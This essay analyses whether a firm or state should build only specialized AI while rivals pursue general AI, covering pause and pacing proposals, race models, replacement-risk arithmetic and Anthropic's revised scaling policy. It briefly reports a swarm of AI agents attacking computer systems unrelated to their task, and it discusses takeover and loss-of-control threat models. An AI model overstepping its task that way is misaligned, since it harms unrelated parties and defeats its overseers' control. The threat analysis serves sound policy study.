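# Unilateral restriction to specialized AI while rivals pursue general AI

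## What restricting oneself to specialized AI means

Unilateral restriction to specialized AI is a policy under which one company or state builds only AI systems made for particular tasks and gives up general AI, with no assurance that its rivals will do the same. The policy is motivated by the worry that general AI could escape human control or give its owners far too much power, while specialized systems could provide much of the benefit at less risk. Most advocates want the whole world to adopt the restriction together, and the effects of one actor adopting it alone are much less clear.

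### Specialized and general AI

A specialized AI is a system built for one domain or task, however capable it is there. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at predicting the shape a protein folds into and useless for anything else. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who opposes building general AI under present conditions, calls such systems narrow. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he ties the word to predictability. He points out that people can't foresee a top chess program's moves but know that it will play chess, and that a developer has to retrain a narrow system to make it do a new task.

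General AI (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The closest existing systems are general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers first train these models to predict text, and because doing that well takes many skills, the models pick up abilities that nobody specifically trained for. Definitions of AGI vary. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially every cognitive task as well as the top human experts, which no single human can do. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, requires only human-level performance on essentially all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition concerns most economically valuable work. These differences help explain why, as Aguirre noted in early 2025, experts placed AGI anywhere from decades away to already here.

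The exact threshold for general AI matters less to a policy of restriction than one might expect. The leading developers are approaching general AI by steadily improving general-purpose models, so an actor that wants to avoid it has to abandon this approach at some point, and choosing that point is difficult.

Suppose a drug company makes a chemistry assistant by taking a general-purpose model, training it further on chemistry papers, connecting it to laboratory databases and blocking every request about anything else. The underlying model could still draft a contract or write software if somebody removed the filter. Whether this counts as specialized AI depends on whether the term describes the finished product or the model somebody had to build first. The second reading is probably more useful here, because the general model carries most of the risk that restraint is meant to avoid and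 most of the know-how that rivals compete over. On that reading, a company that trains the underlying model itself has not restrained itself at all. A company that rents the model has given up building general AI, but it still depends on somebody else to build it.

Specialized systems can still be dangerous. Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more strictly than its narrowness alone would suggest, even if it only answered questions.

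### Aguirre's three-property test

Aguirre draws the line differently. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy (acting with little outside direction), generality (breadth of tasks and the ability to adapt to new ones) and intelligence (competence at those tasks), and he considers systems with a high degree of all three the most dangerous. The table applies this test to his examples.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Treatment Aguirre proposes |
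|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | yes | no | no | Among the least worrying |
| Small language model | no | yes | no | Among the least worrying |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | no | no | yes | Among the least worrying |
| Self-driving car | yes | no | yes | Existing regulation, no extra liability |
| Limited personal assistant | yes | yes | no | Ordinary liability |
| "Oracle" that answers questions but takes no actions | no | yes | yes | Ordinary liability, with serious effort to manage it |
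| Full AGI | yes | yes | yes | Strict liability; nobody should build it for now |

Strict liability means that a developer pays for the harm a system does even if nobody can prove the developer was at fault. Aguirre hopes that the threat of this liability, with personal criminal liability in some cases, would lead companies to drop full AGI until they can control it. As a backstop, he wants governments to set hard limits on computation, starting at 10^27 arithmetic operations in total and 10^20 per second in use. When he wrote, no developer had trained a system with as many as 10^27 operations.

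Aguirre's test permits much more than specialized AI. A general oracle passes, and so does a general system of roughly human ability under firm human control. He would also allow composites, in which people oversee several limited components that are general and highly capable only when they work together. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, claims that "Tool AI" can yield almost everything humanity wants, but Aguirre's tools include general ones, so an actor that builds only specialized systems can't assume the claim applies to them. Tegmark defines "tool AI" even more loosely, as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. His definition sets no limit on breadth, so a general AI that somebody had learned to control would qualify.

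Aguirre's exemption for passive systems is his shakiest. He concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to stop a very general and capable system from being made autonomous. In March 2025 he could still describe general models as mostly assistants that took few actions on their own. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his own company. A developer applying the three-property test today would find current general models much closer to the forbidden combination of all three properties than they were when Aguirre proposed the test.

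### Restricting, pausing and pacing

People often use words like "stopping" or "slowing down" for three different policies, including restriction, which limits the kind of system an actor builds. A restricted developer may keep spending as much as it likes on better protein models, but it never trains a stronger successor to Claude.

A pause at the frontier limits how capable a developer's models can become. (The frontier is the most capable general models that exist at a given time, released or not.) The developer keeps selling the general models it has but trains nothing stronger until the pause ends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, has drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025)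 would keep present AI in use but forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, had already taken about four times that many. The treaty would restrict training runs by the amount of computation they use, whereas a specialized-only policy would restrict them by their purpose.

Pacing limits the speed of AI development, so a company can sincerely favour it while working directly towards general AI. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development when necessary. Amodei, who has adopted the term, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable.

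How much a specialized-only policy demands also depends on where an actor starts. A company that has never trained a general model gives up only its plans to do so, while OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give up their main product. They could instead adopt a milder version, keeping their existing general models without developing them further and building only specialized ones from then on. This would be an indefinite pause on general AI development that leaves their other work unrestricted.

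### Alone or under an agreement

Restraint has different consequences depending on whether others are also bound by it. Under an agreement, each party stops on the understanding that it can check on the others. Much of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers this checking. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would monitor what the chips are doing. An actor that restrains itself alone has no such protection against others building what it declined to build.

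Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China made a deal that nobody enforced elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the current frontier, not general AI, let alone superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at everything). Scher and colleagues admit in their draft that nobody knows how much longer that would take.

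Aguirre also thinks that competition makes it very hard for any party to stop alone, and that developers can usually get around a local ban by moving. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on Amodei's essay, cites a news report in which Anthropic made a similar point about its own position, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this, but it could still be true.

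Tegmark is the partial exception. He points out that countries adopted safety standards for medicines and aircraft on their own, for their own benefit, and harmonized them later, and he expects the same to happen with AI. Unlike adopting strict drug rules, though, forgoing general AI might leave a country much weaker than a neighbour that has it. Tegmark would answer that the neighbour gains nothing, because whoever builds general AI first will lose control of it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the builder could keep control, and people who are confident that it could will find unilateral restraint much harder to defend.

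### Why a firm and a state face different choices

A firm that gives up general AI risks its revenue, its investors and quite possibly its existence. Aguirre explains that general AI is attractive because it can be sold into every sector at once and, at the limit, replace workers outright, in a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, a large part of it wages. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei's essay, observes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive was calling for slower progress. A company that made only protein models could not offer investors the prospect of so large a market.

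A firm that gives up general AI changes rather little for its country. Its domestic competitors keep developing it, its staff can join them, and it can buy access to their models like any other customer. The firm also cannot make competitors stop. Even a voluntary deal among companies can face legal problems, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

A state can bind every developer on its territory, so other domestic developers cannot take over the work that one gives up, but replacement by foreign developers becomes a bigger concern. The state risks its economic weight and, above all, its security. Aguirre reports that military and intelligence leaders see AGI as possibly the biggest change in warfare since nuclear weapons. They fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose lasting outcomes of its choosing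 on everyone else. Unlike a firm, a state must also decide whether its citizens and army may use general models from abroad.

### The competition in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold essentially all of the top ten places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which 祁 (2026) discusses in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each score 62, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes twelfth with 47. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. Kimi ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October. Using a different index from the same firm, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Kimi, the strongest model whose trained parameters anyone can download, was only 93 days behind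 the public frontier on December 3, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American model of that type, was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that downloadable models lag by six to seven months in hacking ability. All these figures exclude unreleased models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The leading developers all pursue general AI, and Aguirre notes that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were founded to build it.

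No leading developer and no major power has adopted a specialized-only policy. Nobody can therefore look up what happened when one did. The evidence comes from mathematical models of technological races, from partial cases such as Microsoft's programme of domain-specific systems, and from analogies with other technologies that states gave up or held back. Whether the policy makes sense for a given actor depends on four questions:

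1. What does the actor give up? The answer depends on how much of general AI's value specialized systems can supply, and on whether the actor can still buy the rest from others.
2. Who replaces it? A leader with a competitor three months behind removes much less from the world than a leader with a competitor three years behind.
3. How do its rivals' behaviour and plans change? They might relax and spend more on safety, or speed up to take the vacant place, or lose a source of ideas they had been copying.
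4. Can it change its mind? An actor that keeps its chips, staff and know-how can return to general AI if the bet goes wrong, though rivals who can see this may doubt that it ever really left.

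## What the restrained actor gives up

A state that builds only specialized AI loses mainly in economic growth, military and intelligence capability, safety research and defence, and influence over international rules. A firm loses revenue and the chance to study the strongest models from the inside.

### Economic growth

General AI could automate most or all labour, including research. Large numbers of AIs doing research could then speed up technological progress, which would raise output further. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this survey and a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth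 of progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. The paper also includes the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

Specialized systems could supply part of this growth. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think it plausible that several superhuman narrow systems could together bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI, but they make the point in one sentence and offer no estimate. They also say that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from leading in its development. A restrained state could benefit in this way only if it were willing to use other countries' general models.

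Specialized AI is the weakest substitute for general AI on tasks that nobody has built a system for. Building one means identifying the task, gathering data and testing the result. That work is clearly worthwhile for protein folding, but often not for the hundreds of small jobs in an insurance office, which a general model can attempt from written instructions. An AI built only to do AI research would also count as specialized, but its main product might be general AI, so a sincere policy of restraint would have to forbid it. A restrained state could therefore probably keep a good share of the gains in science and engineering, but it would miss most of any explosive growth.

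### Military and intelligence capability

Economic and technological superiority tends to lead to military superiority. General AI might also have more direct military uses. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, make a leak-proof missile defence possible or help invent biological weapons.

Much military work is specialized, such as finding submarines in sonar data. Rendall and colleagues observe that scholars of international relations have so far studied mainly the effects of narrow AI on war. A state could field a modern army without general AI, but it would have more trouble matching a rival at intelligence analysis, which draws on many subjects at once, or at finding weaknesses that nobody had thought to look for.

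A developer limited to specialized AI could still train a system to hack, but it couldn't also sell that system for general use, as OpenAI can with its general model Astra. OpenAI announced at the start of September 2026 that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

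### Safety research and defence

A developer that stops building general models loses its best objects of study. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but gives two reasons why this loss might matter. It is often hard to tell whether findings about weaker systems hold for stronger ones, and strong systems could do some of the safety research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated safety researcher of roughly human ability.

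Specialized AI is a poor substitute for general AI in research on general AI. A restrained developer could still study open-weight (downloadable) models or rent access to stronger ones. But it usually couldn't inspect the inner workings of a rented model, and it could study unreleased models only if their owners cooperated.

Cyber defence is easier to handle with specialized AI. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an open letter in which AI companies and other firms argue that AI already lets defenders fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years. A program that only searched software for bugs could do a lot of this work. But there may not be much time to do it. *Cyber chief*, a notice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that the country's cyber chief expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure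 within two years.

### Influence over rules

A state that has already stopped developing general AI has less to bargain with when negotiating a treaty to limit it, although it can still offer a binding promise not to start again. It would also know less about what the newest models can do, and so have less influence when others set standards for them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help governments monitor arms control agreements, in which case a state without it might have to trust somebody else's monitoring.

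Specialized systems could take over some monitoring, such as searching satellite images for data centres. Otherwise a restrained state's influence would have to come from assets unrelated to its own AI: a large market, control of essential chip-making equipment, or military power. Small states would be most affected because they have few such assets.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased general models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies name no algorithms and withhold their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and leave intact the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to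 withstand quantum computers.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, but an attentive government with only specialized systems could have seen from the paper where the research was heading.

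The American government was hearing much more. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports without naming sources that the Trump administration and AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. At least three companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, summarizes press reports that the NSA wanted a small, closed team to do any further work and had itself been testing cryptographic standards with AI for months.

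Everyone else got a warning without details on 2 December, when the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Germany's cyber agency made a similar appeal the next day (Teraz.sk, *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI*, 2026). Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on newer encryption that same week, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). An outside government would hardly have judged it better.

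Britain did better because it had an ally. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, but does not say when. Whitehouse said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

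A specialized-only state with no such ally would have learned on 2 December that a problem existed, but still would not have known which algorithms it affected. The American government probably knew at most about six months before the public, since the companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly and the talks began in the summer. The lead could have been only weeks if the most important finding came late. A close ally would have learned somewhat before the public, whenever Washington chose to tell it. A specialized-only state would also have had no say over the timetable, which the two companies worked out in close consultation with the American government.

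A specialized system might also have made the discovery. Code-breaking is an obvious thing to build a system for, and expert cryptographers using a mathematical AI might have found the same weaknesses. Because the methods are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the models' generality contributed. Several companies reached this point within months of each other while building models for general use, which is some evidence that generality helped. Cryptography is also a fairly favorable case for specialized AI, because every large intelligence agency already knows it is worth attacking.

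Learning late may have done little harm to defence. The remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak, and the new standards already existed. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and his agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. A state that had followed the usual advice about quantum computers would have been partly protected against a weakness it did not know about.

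The loss is larger for espionage. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and upgrading the encryption does not protect messages they have already copied. An uninformed state would have spent months sending messages that adversaries could copy and later read. It would also have had no comparable method for reading anyone else's messages.

Being first has its own dangers. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research. The American lead also may not last. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) covers a report by researchers in Finland and China, who credit Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. These findings differ from the American ones, so they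 show only that others are doing related work. The American government responded by asking companies to stop work in one dangerous domain while they went on building general models, which is nearly the reverse of a specialized-only policy.

### Whether the loser of the race loses everything

Advocates of racing fear that whoever first controls general AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage and leave everyone else at its mercy. That would be much worse than being some months behind in code-breaking, which a state can survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this view in detail before rejecting it. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority for "complete world domination", and they count a system as AGI only if it equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

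On their account, the case for racing depends on four assumptions:

1. Somebody can build AGI soon.
2. An actor that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing, or is likely to.

The argument is strongest if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, the research produces better AI, and the cycle repeats faster each time. A small lead could then become very large. If technology advanced by a century in a decade, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a faster explosion would make it worth more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concludes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Racing would also bring cures and economic growth sooner, and if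 safety research can advance only as fast as the models it studies, going slowly would do little to improve safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, and a side that holds back alone gets the worst result. The dispute is largely about whether holding back alone would really be the worst outcome.

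Katzke and Futerman, who write about superintelligence rather than AGI, think a decisive military advantage depends on two demanding conditions. First, military capability has to jump very quickly, because during a gradual rise other states could develop their own systems and keep rough parity, or interfere before the leader had finished. Second, the new capability has to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

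The second condition looks especially hard to meet. An attacker would need to find nearly all of an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers, or stop nearly every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A technological lead of two and a half years would be very valuable in a conventional war, but it would not obviously be enough to disarm China or the United States. This is less reassuring for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

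The lead might also be temporary. Some analysts expect espionage to erode any advantage quickly, and the best downloadable models are already only months behind the public frontier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if no advantage is decisive, the losers can't be dominated, at least if they act jointly, and may catch up in time. An advocate of racing would reply that today's gaps are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, during which the leader would presumably guard its models more closely. That seems right, so the argument that leads are temporary is only as strong as the case against a very fast takeoff. It is also unclear whether a state that had dismantled its general AI programme could still catch up.

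Katzke and Futerman's main argument against racing starts from the assumptions used to justify it. If a project would let one state disarm the others, the others have good reason to stop it before it succeeds. They could use cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even a limited nuclear strike, hoping to avoid a wider war. A racing state escapes this danger only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals expect to win themselves. The first condition contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, the second is probably impossible at the required scale, and the third implies a close race that any state might lose.

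Rendall and colleagues add that war could start by mistake. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments might both believe they would win. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make them quick to attack in a crisis, and a state falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. A restrained state would still face these dangers, but its own programme would no longer provoke anyone.

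The other great danger is that the winner loses control of what it has built. Rendall and colleagues consider this danger new, whereas the risks of being overtaken and of starting a war are familiar from earlier arms races. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not depend on how likely loss of control is. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner if it escaped, and control is hardest during the kind of sudden jump in capability that would make the system decisive. Racing increases the danger by pushing developers to finish before they have adequate controls. Even if the system stayed under control, Katzke and Futerman expect the few people in charge of it to gain unprecedented power at home, probably at the expense of the liberal democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

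Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the argument less dependent on any one disaster by listing five: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse to dominate the world, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that obeys its users but escapes collective control. These rest on substantially different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. Some could also occur long after the first AGI is built, so winning the race would not by itself make the winner safe. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

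Together these arguments make total loss much less likely than advocates of racing imply when they assume a restrained state would be left with nothing. A state would lose everything because of its restraint only if a rival's AI advanced fast enough to defeat deterrence, nobody stopped the project in time, and the rival kept control of the AI and used its power to dominate. If the rival lost control, the restrained state might be ruined as well, but its own programme might not have saved it. Advocates of racing can fairly answer that even a modest chance of permanent subjection is intolerable.

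None of the three papers defends giving up general AI unilaterally. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing but will race if they believe others will. They propose an agreement that each side can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted if an opponent is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because a state can influence its opponent's behavior. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with others.

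The papers also define racing narrowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing only if its main aim is to reach AGI faster than its competitors, and Katzke and Futerman say the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A state that accepted all their arguments could therefore still develop general AI slowly and carefully, which a specialized-only policy would forbid.

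## Why total risk may not fall

A developer that gives up general AI removes the risk that its own systems would have created. But this does little to reduce demand for general AI, and the developer's customers, investors and researchers can turn to rivals that are still building it. If a rival then builds what the developer declined to build, the risk has only moved from one company to another, and it may even increase if the rival is more reckless.

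### The arithmetic of replacement

A simple way to estimate total risk is to multiply each actor's chance of building general AI first by the chance of catastrophe if it does, and then add up the results. For three actors with chances p₁, p₂ and p₃ of being first and risks r₁, r₂ and r₃, total risk is

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃

In a made-up example, three developers have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being first. Their respective risks of causing a catastrophe are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the leader is also the safest. Total risk is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.17.

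Now the leader restricts itself to specialized AI. If the other two take over its share in proportion to their existing chances, those chances rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Total risk becomes 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24, an increase of seven percentage points, even though nobody has become more reckless.

| Who withdraws | Who takes over its share | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.17 |
| Leader (risk 0.1) | Both others, in proportion | 0.24 |
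| Leader (risk 0.1) | Only the second developer | 0.22 |
| Leader (risk 0.1) | Only the third developer | 0.27 |
| Second developer (risk 0.2) | Both others, in proportion | 0.16 |
| Third developer (risk 0.3) | Both others, in proportion | 0.14 |

With a proportional split, the change in total risk is p × (a − r), where p is the withdrawing developer's chance of being first, r is its risk, and a is the average risk of the others, weighted by their chances. For the leader, the change is 0.5 × (0.24 − 0.1) = 0.07. An equally careful developer with a one-in-ten chance of being first would raise the total by only 0.014 by withdrawing, so the replacement argument applies mainly to leaders.

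The leader's withdrawal would still help if it made the remaining developers safer, but their risks would have to fall by about 29 percent to bring the total back to 0.17. This could happen if general AI arrived later and safety researchers made good use of the time. Suppose each extra year cut the risk by a fifth (another invented number). A 29 percent reduction would then take about a year and a half, and a three-month delay would lower the risk by only about 5 percent. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On these assumptions, delay alone would not make up for losing the safest developer.

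### Assumptions that reverse the result

The most obvious exception is a reckless developer. If the third developer withdraws, total risk falls to about 0.14. Even the second developer lowers the total by leaving, because most of its share goes to a safer developer. The replacement argument can't be true of every developer at once, since they can't all be safer than average, though they can all believe they are.

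A leader may underestimate its own risk. If its real risk were 0.3 rather than 0.1, total risk would have started at 0.27, and the leader's withdrawal would have lowered the total to 0.24. Outsiders often dispute a company's view of its own safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

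The calculation also assumes that somebody will certainly build general AI. If the leader's withdrawal left a 30 percent chance that nobody did so in the period that matters, total risk would be 0.7 × 0.24, or just under 0.17. A 30 percent chance is plausible if the leader is years ahead or if its exit helps bring about a wider agreement, but much less so if two capable competitors are close behind.

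Another assumption is that only the first general AI matters. Suppose instead that all three developers eventually build one and that each carries an independent risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Without the leader it is 0.44, so withdrawal lowers the total risk even though the leader was the safest. The main reply is that a safe early system might protect people from dangerous later ones. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, it matters a good deal who builds general AI first.

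Finally, the danger from rivals may depend on whether the leader stays in the race. Amodei accepts that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further and argues that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence too. If so, staying causes some of the danger that supporters of the replacement argument treat as a reason to stay.

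### How rivals take over what was left

If Anthropic stopped building general AI, its rivals could replace much of that work without acquiring any of its resources. OpenAI and Google already have their own chips, staff and customers, and they would keep building. Any resources Anthropic gave up would mostly affect how soon they build general AI and which of them does so first.

Customers can probably move fastest. A business that rents a model over the internet can sometimes switch by changing a few settings and repeating its tests. Large organizations take longer when they have built a model into their daily work. KPMG, for example, is making Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. An early case suggests that a delay can lose a developer customers, at least for a while. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly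 six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several months before Claude reached the public, and quickly became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic later caught up and had the highest-ranked public model by late 2026, but it had never stopped building general models.

Investment moves more slowly than share prices. A company keeps the money it has already raised when shareholders sell, so a restrained developer would mainly lose access to new funding. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Less than two weeks later, it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and Nolan reports that its shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened. Investors evidently did not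 panic at a short delay, but the announcement also contained other news, and six weeks of extra safety work differs greatly from abandoning the product they had paid for.

Whether rivals get the chips depends largely on who owns them. A developer that owns its chips could keep them from rivals by using them for specialized AI. If it rents them from a cloud company, that company will look for another tenant, which could easily be a competitor. Rivalry does little to prevent such deals. In 2026, Anthropic announced a data-centre partnership with Elon Musk, whose own AI business competes with it. Even so, released chips would not help a rival immediately, because a new tenant needs time to adapt its software and move its training runs.

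Researchers may be the most valuable thing to lose, because they take their know-how with them. Restraint does not necessarily drive them away. Nolan reports that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Some people, including Jacob Coxon, have left Anthropic over safety concerns. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once they heard this. A company that gave up general AI altogether would probably attract more people like these, but it would also lose many of those who most wanted to build general models, whom a rival would most like to hire.

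### Anthropic's broken or revised promise

The closest thing to a real test of the replacement argument came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy linked capabilities to safeguards. For instance, before releasing a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to be able to block this use and protect the model from theft. If it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others followed.

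In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stricter protection than Anthropic could provide, managers could first approve temporary measures as strong as the required ones. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights (the trained parameters). It also promised to "pause training" of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

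Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no such general promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, which includes keeping its existing protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to stop most theft by states, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

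Anthropic's central argument is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful of them "would set the pace", and the paused developer could no longer do useful safety work. In terms of the arithmetic, Anthropic is claiming that its own risk is below the average of those who would replace it, and that a pause would not lower their risk enough to compensate. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

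The earlier promise had never been entirely unconditional either. Williams and Freund trace the exceptions through the successive versions:

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | If a competitor is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses | It may loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
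| 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic uses equally strong temporary measures or pauses | It may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic makes no general promise to pause | It promises stronger safeguards only in certain competitive situations |

The change is still substantial. Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if competitors were careless. Now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors are careful or far behind.

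### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 contains the promises that depend on what rivals do. The most important ones concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

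Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard a competitor has introduced, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay for this.

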